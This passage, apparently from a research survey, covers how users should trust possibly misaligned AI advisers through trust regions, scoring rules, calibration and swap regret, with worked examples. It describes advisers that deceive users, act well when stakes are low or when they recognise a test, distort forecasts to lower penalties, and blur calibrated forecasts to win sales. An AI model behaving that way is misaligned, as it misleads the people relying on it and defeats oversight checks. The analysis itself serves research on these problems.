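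Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, studied a client who does account for the expert's bias, extending Crawford and Sobel's model to give the client independent, unbiased information. She shows that this information might make the expert's messages less informative, so a client with a second opinion can learn less from the first. With a committed platform, by contrast, the user lost nothing from the independent review, which cut the platform's sales by a sixth.

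## How far to trust an adviser that may be misaligned

A user who knows that an adviser earns a commission can allow for that bias. Users of an AI system often don't know whether it is honest or may be pursuing an aim that nobody has identified. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how such a user should act on the advice. In their model, the adviser truthfully reports what it knows with probability α, the *alignment probability*. With probability 1 − α, it is misaligned and can send any message. The user knows α but can't tell which kind of adviser sent a given message.

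The user chooses a rule for turning messages into actions and judges the rule by

α × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any misaligned adviser could cause).

The most harmful advice a misaligned adviser can give depends on how the user responds to it, so doing the opposite of what the adviser recommends is no protection. If a user buys whenever the adviser says "decline", a misaligned adviser could do the most harm by giving honest advice. The user can still ignore the adviser.

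### Why the purchase example needs 70%

Suppose the adviser knows for certain whether the product suits the user. A user who follows a truthful adviser gets 0.3 on average. The most harmful adviser recommends every bad match and no good ones, which gives the user −0.7. Following the advice is therefore worth

0.3α − 0.7(1 − α) = α − 0.7,

and the adviser helps only if α is above 0.7. At α = 0.8 the advice is worth 0.1. At α = 0.6 following it would lose 0.1, so the user should ignore it, even though the adviser is more likely honest than not.

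The messages still carry some information at that point. With α = 0.6, the user hears "buy" for 60% of good matches and, in the worst case, 40% of bad ones. Hearing "buy" then raises the probability of a good match from 0.3 to 0.18/0.46, or 0.39. The user needs a probability above 0.5 to buy, and "buy" raises it to 0.5 only at α = 0.7. At α = 0.5, the worst adviser can cancel out the honest one, because the user hears "buy" for half of the good matches and half of the bad ones, and the belief stays at 0.3. The adviser is therefore informative once α exceeds one half, but this user starts out reluctant to buy and needs stronger evidence.

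Dworczak and Smolin give a formula for any user with two actions and no private information. Let G be the average gain from the purchases a fully trusted truthful adviser would recommend, and L the average loss from the purchases it would advise against. The threshold is

max{L, G} / (L + G).

Here G is 0.3 and L is 0.7. The threshold drops to one half only when G and L are equal, as they would be for a product that suits half of all users. The adviser has to be more trustworthy the further the decision already leans one way. If the product suited 90% of users, for example, they would buy without advice, and the adviser would be useful to them only if α were above 0.9.

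An adviser's errors also raise the threshold. The careful adviser from the first section recommended 90% of good matches and 20% of bad ones. For that adviser, G is 0.13 and L is 0.53, so the threshold is 0.53/0.66, or about 0.80. Imperfect information reduces both the damage a misaligned adviser does and the good an honest one does, but for this user it reduces the good by a larger proportion.

In this kind of problem, the best rule is for the user to take every message at face value above the threshold and none below it.

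### Trust regions and a doctor with an AI

Users with their own evidence can trust an adviser's report partially. Dworczak and Smolin's main theorem covers the general case, in which the adviser reports a belief about the state and the user may have private information. Every optimal rule is equivalent to one that uses a *trust region*, a set of reported beliefs that the user takes at face value. If the report falls inside the region, the user combines it with their own evidence by Bayes' rule. If it falls outside, the user replaces it with the nearest belief in the region and then applies Bayes' rule. The user never needs to distort their own evidence as an extra precaution.

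With only two possible states, the region is an interval around the prior. When α is one half or less, the interval contains only the prior, so the user ignores the adviser. In the standard version of this case, where any extra information improves the user's decision a little, the interval widens steadily as α rises above one half and covers the whole range only at α = 1. Below that, it excludes the most extreme reports because an honest adviser rarely has reason to make them, while a misaligned one would make them often if the user believed them.

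Their worked example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs further tests. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy. An AI system reads an x-ray and reports a probability of illness, and the doctor forms a separate probability from an interview. Both sources are equally informative, with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the simplest version a right decision pays 1 and a wrong one 0. The trust region then runs from a lower limit c to 1 − c, where, for α above one half,

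c = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α).

At α = 0.75 the limits are 0.36 and 0.64. Suppose the AI reports a 99% chance of illness and the doctor's own estimate is 30%. If the doctor takes the report at face value, the combined estimate is 98%, and the doctor orders tests. Under the trust region, the doctor treats the report as 64%, gets a combined estimate of 43%, and doesn't order tests. No report from this AI, however confident, can lead this doctor to order a test. A doctor whose own estimate was 40% would order one, because the combined estimate would be 54%.

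Under these assumptions, a doctor working alone makes the right decision 75% of the time, and a doctor with an AI that is certain to be honest does so 83% of the time. The worst-case averages between these two cases are as follows.

| α | Reports taken at face value | Right decisions, using the trust region | Right decisions, trusting every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 75.0% | 54.2% |
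| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 1 | all | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The gains from using the AI are small until α is high. The trust region helps more by preventing the losses in the last column. A doctor who trusts every report does better than one working alone only if α is above about 0.86.

If missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the region shifts upwards, so the doctor trusts high reports further than before and is more sceptical of low ones. Dworczak and Smolin prove more generally that the region moves towards beliefs at which the user's decision is less sensitive to new information. They also point out that hospitals tend to use imaging AI as a second reader or to prioritise cases. Their example is DrAid, a chest x-ray system that the US regulator cleared as a triage aid and not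 for stand-alone decisions.

### What "nearest" means

Dworczak and Smolin measure nearness by what a mistake would cost the user. Let U(m) be the highest payoff the user can expect when their belief, before adding their own evidence, is m. If they act on m′ instead, the loss is

D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − ∇U(m′) · (m − m′),

where ∇U(m′) is the slope of U at m′. This is the *Bregman distance* from m to m′. The last two terms, taken together, are the payoff at belief m from the actions that would have been best at m′. In the doctor's case U(m) = 1 − m + m², and the distance comes out as (m − m′)². A doctor who acts on 0.64 when the right belief was 0.95 loses 0.31², or about 10 percentage points of accuracy. In other problems the distance from m to m′ can differ from the distance back.

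A misaligned adviser chooses the trusted report that is farthest from the truth by the same measure. That report always lies on the boundary of the trusted region, so the user can add beliefs in the interior to fill any holes without doing harm.

The region can always be made connected, so that it forms a single piece, but it need not be convex. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its beliefs. With three or more states, adding that line can give a misaligned adviser a report that does more damage than either end, and the extra harm can outweigh what the user gains from more honest reports. The proof of connectedness instead represents each of the user's strategies by its payoff in every state. Whatever the adviser knows, a mixture of two strategies already in use can't be worse for the user than the worse of the two, so the user can safely add strategies that do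 at least as well as these mixtures. The beliefs at which the added strategies are optimal link the two original beliefs, possibly along a curve.

### Why the user need not commit

Commitment makes no difference to the user here, although it made a large difference to the commission-earning adviser. Dworczak and Smolin treat the problem as a zero-sum game between the user and the misaligned adviser and prove that, with finitely many signals, each side has a strategy that is best against the other's. The user therefore gets the same guaranteed payoff whether they announce a rule beforehand or respond to each message as it comes.

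In this equilibrium, reports inside the trust region come only from the honest adviser, so a rational user believes them. Reports outside it come from both honest and misaligned advisers, in proportions such that Bayes' rule gives exactly the belief on the boundary. In the purchase example with α = 0.8, a good match produces "buy" 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. The probability of a good match after "buy" is then 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, and the user buys because that is the best choice given this belief.

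The result depends on the misaligned adviser being a pure opponent. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) studies an adviser with aims of its own. In that setting, the same rule can lead to several patterns of behaviour, and the user plans for the worst of them. A rule that binds in every case does well only if the adviser happens to cooperate. The user can guarantee more by letting a fixed rule decide most cases and keeping discretion over the rest.

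### More possible answers, less need for honesty

A low α matters less when the question has many possible answers. Suppose exactly one of ten products suits the user, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the user guesses, the choice is right 10% of the time. If the user follows an adviser who knows the answer, the choice is right with probability at least α, because a misaligned adviser can at worst always name a wrong product. An adviser that is honest only 20% of the time therefore at least doubles the user's chances.

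If there are two products and the adviser is equally likely to be honest or a liar, a liar can make the messages worthless by always naming the wrong product. With ten products, the liar has to spread its lies over nine wrong answers. The messages are then worthless only if each product is named equally often whichever one is right, and the liar can achieve this only if α, the probability that the adviser is honest, is at most 1/10.

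Dworczak and Smolin call this limit the *minimal viable alignment*: the highest α at which a misaligned adviser can still make the messages carry no information about the state. For N states it lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. It is 1/N if the adviser always learns the state, as in the ten-product case. But in an example where the adviser's beliefs are spread symmetrically over a ball of possible beliefs, it is 1/2 for any number of states.

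Above this limit, the adviser benefits every user for whom any change in belief would be useful. Users with only a few options may need a higher α. If the user in the ten-product example can decline to buy, and gains 1 from the right product but loses 1 from a wrong one, following the advice is worth α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1 in the worst case. The adviser is then useful only when α is above one half.

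### Can anyone know α?

The model assumes that α is given, but a user of an AI system has no obvious way to find it. The value of a fixed rule is linear in α, so for a single decision, a user who thinks α could be anything from 0.6 to 1, with an average of 0.8, should act exactly as if it were 0.8. A user who wants protection against the lowest plausible value should use 0.6 instead, which in the purchase example means ignoring the adviser.

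Overestimating α lowers accuracy much less with a trust region than with full trust. If the doctor assumes α is 0.75 when it is actually 0.5, the trust region's worst-case accuracy is 73.1%, about two percentage points below the doctor's accuracy working alone. A doctor who trusted every report would be right 54.2% of the time.

Experience with an adviser is weaker evidence than it looks, because a misaligned adviser can behave well while the stakes are low. Testing an AI before use has the same problem if the system can recognise the test. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a user repeatedly decides whether to delegate a task to an agent that reports its confidence. The user never delegates if they think the agent's ability is too low. If they rate it higher, they delegate when it reports high confidence, and if they think it very able, they may delegate whatever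 it reports. Full honesty is not an equilibrium in the last period. If the user took every confident report to be honest, the result of the task would reveal nothing about the agent's type, so a failed bluff could not damage its reputation. A record of confident reports and successes therefore partly reflects the agent's choices about what to report.

A single number also leaves out what happens when many people use the same system. Suppose 1,000 users follow an adviser with α = 0.8, each gaining 0.1 on average in the worst case. If the adviser's alignment were drawn separately for each user, their total gain would be close to 100, with a standard deviation of about 19. If they all use one model that is either aligned or not, the total is about +300 with probability 0.8 and about −700 with probability 0.2. The average is still 100, so the two cases are equivalent under Dworczak and Smolin's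 criterion, though a regulator would have good reason to distinguish them. Misalignment is easier to detect when many people use one model, because they can compare their purchases, but they would have little time to do so if the model did all its harm at once.

### A self-interested adviser is easier to guard against

The worst case is an adviser that wants the user to fail. Commercial advisers usually want something else and hurt the user only along the way. Suppose the misaligned adviser in the purchase example is after commission, so that it says "buy" to everyone. It then recommends the good matches along with the bad ones, and following it costs the user 0.4 instead of 0.7. The advice is worth

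0.3α − 0.4(1 − α) = 0.7α − 0.4,

which is positive once α exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. Knowing the adviser's motive thus lowers the required alignment from 70% to 57%. The worst-case rule throws away useful advice whenever α lies between the two.

Most earlier models of partly truthful senders assume a motive of this kind, according to Dworczak and Smolin's review. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes one by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in which the sender communicates through an intermediary that it can influence with some probability. In the purchase example, an official disclosure rule might govern 80% of the platform's messages, while the sales team writes "buy" in the other 20%. The platform can still sell to 600 users in 1,000 if it tightens the official rule to recommend 2/7 of bad matches, since the total share of bad matches recommended is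 then 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7. The user again gains nothing. But if the rule governs fewer than 4/7 of the messages, "buy" isn't believable even when the rule recommends no bad matches, and sales fall to zero.

Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025) study public opinion when two interested parties pull beliefs in opposite directions. Citizens take messages within a moderate interval at face value and treat more extreme ones as if they lay at its nearest end, much as the doctor does. An audience can therefore be right to discount extreme claims even if nobody is trying to harm it.

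Yachbes and Tardos, who assume the misaligned AI's aim is known, also prove a limit on how much it can help when the facts are close to independent. If the user's prior gives every combination of n facts at least 1 − η times the probability it would have if the facts were independent, the AI's advice can add at most ηn correct guesses. For ten products and η = 0.05, the limit is half a correct guess. In Dworczak and Smolin's worst case, an adviser that is certainly misaligned adds nothing.

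I therefore read the worst-case threshold as a rule for advisers with unknown aims in high-stakes settings, such as a medical system whose failures nobody can predict. It is too strict for a shopping assistant with an obvious interest in sales.

### Limiting what the AI can influence

A user can also limit the harm by controlling what the AI sees. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who decides which facts about patients to give an AI that may be aligned or may want to do harm. The designer knows what share of patients need a treatment but not how these facts relate to that need. The AI reports this relationship, and the designer treats each group whose reported chance of success is at least one half. The payoffs are the same as in the purchase example, with treatment in place of buying.

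The AI can lie about which patients need treatment, but its report has to agree with the known overall share. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients need treatment, and the designer gives the AI a fact that separates 300 patients from the other 700. Treating those 300 gives an average payoff across all 1,000 patients that ranges from 0.3, if all of them need treatment, to −0.3, if none do. The AI can't get the 700 treated, because it would have to claim that at least 350 of them need treatment, and the designer knows that only 300 patients do.

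Giving the AI this information is worth 0.3α − 0.3(1 − α), so the designer should do so when α exceeds one half. (Here α is still the probability of alignment, whereas Fudenberg and Liang use it for the weight on the worst case.) Dworczak and Smolin's threshold for the same payoffs was 0.7, because their misaligned adviser could recommend all 700 bad matches without being caught. A platform or regulator that stopped an adviser from recommending a product to more users than it is known to suit would therefore lower the probability of alignment that users need to trust it from 70% to 50%.

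The designer can reduce the risk further by giving the AI a fact that singles out only 100 patients. The best case is then 0.1 and the worst is −0.1. This helps a designer who can't accept a loss above a certain size, but a designer who cares only about the average does better with all 300 whenever α is above one half.

Base rates give less protection when the outcome is harder to predict. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients need treatment and the AI can separate 400 patients from the other 600. It can claim that two thirds of the 600 need treatment and none of the 400 do, which matches the known total. If in fact the 400 are the ones who need it, the designer treats 600 people who don't and gets −0.6. Fudenberg and Liang show that this problem arises when between one third and two thirds of a group need treatment. In this example, the designer should let the AI separate the 400 from the 600 only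 if α is above 2/3. If α is between 1/2 and 2/3, the designer should instead give the AI a fact that singles out just under 200 patients, which caps both the gain and the loss at about 0.2. If α is below 1/2, the designer should give the AI no information.

The designer may also know limits on how strong the new evidence could be. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer can choose those limits, it should share everything when α is above 0.65 and nothing when α is below about 0.29. Between those values, the best facts to share can prove that a patient needs treatment but can't prove that a patient doesn't. At α = 0.5, for example, the AI should be able to prove need for about 16% of patients, and at least about 16% of any group it picks should need treatment. The designer then gains about 0.03 per patient on average, compared with no gain under the earlier approach.

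The set of lies that a designer can't detect comes from Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2022), where the sender can secretly change which states produce which messages as long as each message goes out as often as before. If the two sides' interests are opposed in the relevant sense, the receiver learns nothing from the messages. Fudenberg and Liang's designer can still learn something because the AI may be aligned.

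*Robust Trust* and *Friend or Foe* give different advice about private information. In *Robust Trust*, by Dworczak and Smolin, users should never share their own evidence with the adviser, since a misaligned one could use it to choose a more damaging message. In *Friend or Foe*, by Fudenberg and Liang, the AI needs the extra facts to be of any help. A doctor could follow both by giving the AI the x-ray and withholding the interview notes, but an honest system would then miss whatever it would have found by reading the two together.

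Both models also have the AI report probabilities, but a language model usually gives advice in prose. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) extends Fudenberg and Liang's setting to prose advice. It compares a decision-maker who uses only the baseline facts with a perfectly rational reader who knows how the AI's wording relates to the truth. The rational reader's payoff is the most that an aligned AI and a human could achieve together. A real reader who misjudges the wording will get less, even if the AI is honest.

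## Forecasts: scoring the adviser and checking calibration

An adviser often gives a forecast, such as a 60% chance that a product will suit the buyer, that can be checked against later events. A designer can then pay the adviser for accuracy, but the payment has to ensure that the adviser gains nothing by misreporting. A user can also compare past forecasts with what happened, and this record has to show that following the advice is better than ignoring it.

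### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. It is *proper* if the adviser expects its best score when it reports its true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier score. Let r be the forecast, and let y be 1 if the product suits the user and 0 if it does not. The penalty is (r − y)². An adviser that believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

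p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p, so the adviser minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting its true belief. An adviser that believes the probability is 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.3 and 0.30 if it reports 0.6.

Some penalties that look just as sensible don't work. If the penalty is the distance between r and y, the same adviser's expected penalty is 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r = 0.3 + 0.4r, so it does best to report 0 rather than 0.3. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers already use it to train language models to predict text.

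They also use a result by Gneiting and Raftery (2007), who showed that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve. The adviser's payment is the height, at the actual outcome, of the tangent to the curve at the reported belief. A misreport lowers the adviser's expected payment by the gap between the curve and that tangent at the true belief. This gap is the same Bregman distance that Dworczak and Smolin's doctor used to find the nearest trusted belief.

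The penalty for a false forecast also has to outweigh what the adviser gains by misreporting. Suppose the adviser earns a commission of 1 per sale and pays k times the quadratic penalty, and a trusting user buys whenever the forecast probability of a good match is at least 0.5. To sell a product it knows is a bad match, the adviser has to report 0.5 and incur a penalty of k/4, so any k above 4 deters the lie. If the adviser believes the probability is 0.4, reporting 0.5 adds only k/100 to its expected penalty, so k has to exceed 100. For any k, the adviser still reports 0.5 when its belief is below 0.5 but close enough to it.

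Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, developed scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision, such as a company division that misstates demand to attract research money. In the purchase example, the designer could deduct the commission from the adviser's reward after every sale, which would leave only the penalty. The designer would need to know the adviser's stake to do this.

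### When the forecast changes the decision

The proof of honesty treats p(1 − p) as a constant. This assumption fails when the user acts on the forecast and the designer can score only the forecast for the option the user chose. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance, and the user picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest adviser leads the user to pick A and expects a penalty of 0.25. If the adviser says that A has a 5% chance and reports B truthfully, the user picks B. The designer then never scores the false forecast about A, and the adviser expects a penalty of only 0.09. The user's chance of success drops from 50% to 10%.

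The adviser gains because B is easier to predict. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case in which the best action could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to lead to a bad one. An adviser scored with the quadratic rule always prefers the action with the certain bad outcome.

Their remedy is to give or sell the adviser shares in the user's result. Suppose each share pays 1 if the chosen option succeeds, the adviser can buy fractions of a share, and the price of a further share equals the number already bought. If the adviser recommends A, it buys shares until the price reaches 0.5, its estimate of A's chance of success. It pays 0.125 for shares worth 0.25, so it expects a profit of 0.125. If it recommends B, it stops at 0.1, its estimate for B, and expects a profit of 0.005. It therefore recommends A, and the user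 can infer from its purchase how likely it thinks A is to succeed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every proper rule for this problem works like this. Besides an honest recommendation, the only thing the designer can give an expert a strict incentive to report is the expected payoff of the recommended action. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the spread of possible outcomes, would again favour options that are easy to predict. With several experts, the rule must not let any expert profit when the project fails. The designer also can't tie pay to how much a report changes the decision, so an expert with nothing useful to add still expects to earn something.

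Giving the adviser a share of the user's result is expensive when the adviser has an outside interest. The commission-earning adviser recommends bad matches until its concern for the user outweighs its commission, so its share would have to exceed the user's whole result.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a user who wants honest forecasts for every option. The user must choose each option with positive probability, and the designer divides the score for the chosen option by that probability. If the user takes the favoured option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, a penalty on the other option is multiplied by 20. An honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, whichever option it favours. Claiming that A has a 5% chance raises the total to 0.54.

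This honesty requires the user to take option B one time in twenty, which lowers the chance of success from 50% to 48%. If the user cuts that to one time in a thousand, the designer has to multiply the rare penalties by 1,000. A hospital also couldn't easily give one patient in twenty the treatment it believes is worse to keep an adviser honest.

A second adviser can make randomising unnecessary. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies zero-sum payments, under which one adviser's gain is another's loss. With two advisers, each could pay its own quadratic penalty and receive the other's. The term p(1 − p) appears in both penalties and cancels out, so neither adviser gains by steering the user towards a predictable option. Under one way of combining the forecasts, each adviser does best by being strictly honest about every option, even though the user always takes the one that looks best. The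 advisers cannot jointly gain from the payments by colluding, but two advisers with the same outside interest in option B could still promote it.

All these methods need an outcome that somebody eventually observes. Without one, a designer may have to score AI systems on their reports about each other.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also affect the event it predicts. A forecast of a bank run may lead depositors to withdraw their money. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

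Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Suppose a 30% forecast of a run is a fixed point, and each one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance a quarter of a point in the same direction. An adviser scored with the quadratic rule minimizes its expected penalty by forecasting 20%, which lowers the true chance to 27.5%. The forecast is then 7.5 points too low, but the expected penalty is 0.205, compared with 0.21 for forecasting 30%, because the outcome is more predictable.

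In that case the distortion happens to calm depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The expected quadratic penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an adviser that forecasts honestly scores equally well whether a run is unlikely or probable. An adviser free to report anything does best by forecasting a 100% chance of a run. Under their formula, that forecast makes a run 94.6% likely, and the expected penalty is only 0.054.

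These errors are common in their model because, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it is one of the extreme forecasts. In 948 simulated problems with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the designer can make the error arbitrarily small, but only with very uneven penalties. If each one-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by half a point and the designer wants errors below 0.01, their construction penalizes a misreport near two thirds about 360 times as heavily as one near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

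A developer can avoid the problem by changing the training objective. The developer can publish a forecast, observe what happens, fit the next forecast to those outcomes, and repeat, rather than reward the adviser for the combined effect of its forecast. Starting from 20% in the first bank example, this gives 27.5%, then 29.4%, and approaches 30%. The process ends at an honest forecast, and no score influences whether that forecast is a calm fixed point or a disastrous one. The starting point may determine which one the process reaches, so the developer still has to check where it ends. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

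### Calibration and swap regret

Users rarely set an adviser's pay, but they can check its record. *Calibration* is the property that events forecast at probability f happen in a share f of cases. A common measure of the error over T forecasts is

K = Σ (N_f / T) × |ȳ_f − f|,

where the sum runs over the forecasts used, N_f is the number of times the adviser gave forecast f, and ȳ_f is the share of those cases that succeeded.

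*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) stresses that calibration is different from accuracy. In the purchase example, an adviser that says 0.3 to everybody is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that says 1 for every good match and 0 for every bad one.

*Swap regret* measures what the user would have gained by replacing each action, wherever they took it, with the best alternative. If the user took action a_t when the state was y_t, it is

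max over φ of Σ [u(φ(a_t), y_t) − u(a_t, y_t)],

where φ is any rule that replaces one action with another, such as "decline whenever I bought".

Suppose an adviser gives 100 forecasts of 0.6 and the user buys each time. If 60 products suit the user, the purchases yield 60 − 40 = 20. Declining every time would have yielded only 0, so swap regret is 0. If only 40 suit the user, the purchases yield −20. Replacing "buy" with "decline" would have saved 20, so swap regret is 20, and the calibration error is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

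Ordinary regret compares the user's results with those of taking the same action every time. Suppose the adviser also gives 100 forecasts of 0.4, the user declines each time, and 60 of those products would have been good. Always declining or always buying would have beaten the user's results by 20. Swapping the two actions would have beaten them by 40, because each set of forecasts led the user to the wrong action.

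A user who follows perfectly calibrated forecasts has no swap regret, because a share f of the cases with forecast f succeeded and the user took the best action for that share. A user can also have no swap regret when the forecasts are miscalibrated. If 100 forecasts of 0.9 lead to 70 successes, the calibration error is 0.2, but buying was still right. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) therefore measures the most payoff that users can lose by trusting miscalibrated forecasts, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) presents this measure as the natural one from the user's side, since it is zero only if everyone can safely take the forecasts at face value.

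### Correlated equilibrium

Calibration is also closely connected to obedience. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights are a familiar example. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) considered two players who play a game repeatedly, make calibrated forecasts of each other's actions and choose their best responses to those forecasts. Their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, even though no mediator exists. Conversely, for every correlated equilibrium, some calibrated learning rule leads the players to it.

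The reason is that zero swap regret is the obedience condition applied to a record. For every action a that the user took and every alternative b,

(1/T) Σ [u(b, y_t) − u(a, y_t)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the periods in which the user took a. This is the earlier obedience inequality, with observed frequencies in place of the prior and the adviser's rule. An auditor with a log of actions and outcomes can therefore check whether following the advice was a best response without knowing how the adviser works.

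### One forecast for many users

An AI adviser may serve millions of people with different payoffs, and it can't tailor its forecasts to each. Full calibration would protect them all, but it is very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao et al., 2021) proposes *decision calibration*, which requires forecasts to be right only for a stated set of decision problems. A user whose problem is in the set can compute their expected loss from the forecasts, and it will match their real average loss. They also can't do better by switching to a decision rule designed for another problem in the set. The forecaster can publish the set so that users can check whether it covers their problem. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the idea to losses that are not linear in the outcome.

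Other algorithms protect every user without a published list. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) makes forecasts unbiased on a chosen collection of events instead of calibrated. When the forecast is a single number, every user who follows it has swap regret that grows only as the square root of the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, total regret is about 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 1% to 0.1%. With calibrated forecasts, the guaranteed rate gets exponentially worse as the number of quantities to forecast grows. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) strengthens the guarantee by bounding the expected largest swap regret among all users with a given number of actions.

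### Calibrated advice that is worth nothing

The commission-maximising rule from the purchase example passes all these tests. Written as forecasts, it assigns a 0.5 probability of a good match to 600 users in 1,000, half of whom get one, and a probability of 0 to the other 400, none of whom would have got one. The calibration error and the swap regret are therefore both zero, yet the users gain nothing from the advice.

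| Forecasts | Calibration error | Average quadratic penalty | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fully informed: 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Honest, imperfectly informed: 0.66 or 0.05 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Commission-maximising: 0.5 or 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Always the prior: 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The four advisers receive different quadratic penalties, but an auditor can't infer an adviser's motive from its penalty. A penalty of 0.15 could come from an adviser that hides what it knows or from an honest one with poor evidence. To tell these apart, the auditor would have to find out what the adviser could have said, for example by running the same model without the seller's instructions.

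Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show how general this problem is. In their model, an adviser makes a forecast every period. The user knows nothing about the adviser's strategy or the process behind the events, and takes the forecasts at face value as long as they pass a calibration test on past data. Failing the test lowers the adviser's payoff. When events follow a stable random pattern, an informed adviser's highest possible long-run payoff equals what it could get by committing to a disclosure rule in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

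Calibration thus stands in for commitment, and in the purchase example the test benefits the platform but not the user.

The proof uses the fact that calibration allows an adviser to blend its honest forecasts but not to sharpen them, and the commission-maximising rule requires only blending. Suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The forecaster can blur these to 60% and 40% by saying 60% on two thirds of the 80% days and one third of the 20% days, and 40% on the rest. These blurred forecasts still pass the calibration test, but exaggerating to 100% and 0% would fail it.

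Advisers may have other reasons to make their forecasts less precise. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts but loses engagement, because users with a clear answer spend less time on the site. When the true chances are 5% and 95%, the calibrated forecasts that are best for the platform can be 15% and 85%. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass a calibration test on any sequence of events, although an informed forecaster can gain more from the test.

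Real tests also have to allow some error, because an honest adviser that forecasts 50% for 100 even-chance events will miss by about four percentage points on average through luck alone. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a designer that chooses the forecasts that benefit it most, subject to a fixed limit on calibration error, when the user trusts those forecasts. In the purchase example, a limit of 0.05 lets the platform forecast 0.5 to 700 users, only 300 of whom get a good match. The average user then loses 0.1, which is worse than having no adviser.

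### Users who learn from experience

A user may ignore the stated probabilities and learn from experience what tends to happen after the adviser says "buy". *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies an adviser that knows the user's learning method and can change its rule for giving advice at any time. If the user's method keeps swap regret low, the adviser can't do much better than by committing to its best rule.

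To derive the limit in the purchase example, suppose the user buys in a share q of cases. At most 0.3 of all cases are good matches, so the user's average payoff is at most 0.3 − (q − 0.3) = 0.6 − q. Declining every time would have given 0, so average swap regret is at least q − 0.6. If the user's total swap regret is 20 over 1,000 decisions, the adviser can have made at most 620 sales.

This limits what a platform can gain by being honest until users rely on it and then loosening its rule. Suppose it gives 500 honest recommendations, of which 150 are to buy, and then says "buy" every time. A user who keeps buying as long as "buy" has paid off overall starts the second phase 150 ahead, loses 0.4 per purchase on average, and stops after about 375 more purchases. The platform makes about 525 sales in total, fewer than the 600 it would have made by following the commission-maximising rule throughout.

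The user's mistakes can hurt the adviser more than they help it. In an example from Lin and Chen with the same payoffs as the purchase example, the share of sales that the adviser can guarantee drops from 0.6 to at most about 0.46 if the user's average payoff may fall 0.01 short of the best response. At a posterior of one half the user is almost indifferent, so even small mistakes can lose the adviser many sales.

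Users with more than two options need a better learning method. Many standard algorithms favour whichever action has the best total record after a given message, which keeps ordinary regret low but not swap regret. Jain and Perchet show how an adviser can exploit such a user in an example with four options. The true chance of an event is 20% in half the periods and 80% in the rest. For the first half of the interaction, the adviser says "low" at 20% and "high" at 80%, then it switches the two words. "Low" now means 80%, but the event's overall frequency after "low" climbs only slowly from 20% towards 50%. The user therefore spends most of the second half choosing an action that suits neither true probability. The adviser's average utility is about 2.55 per period, compared with 2 under its best calibrated strategy.

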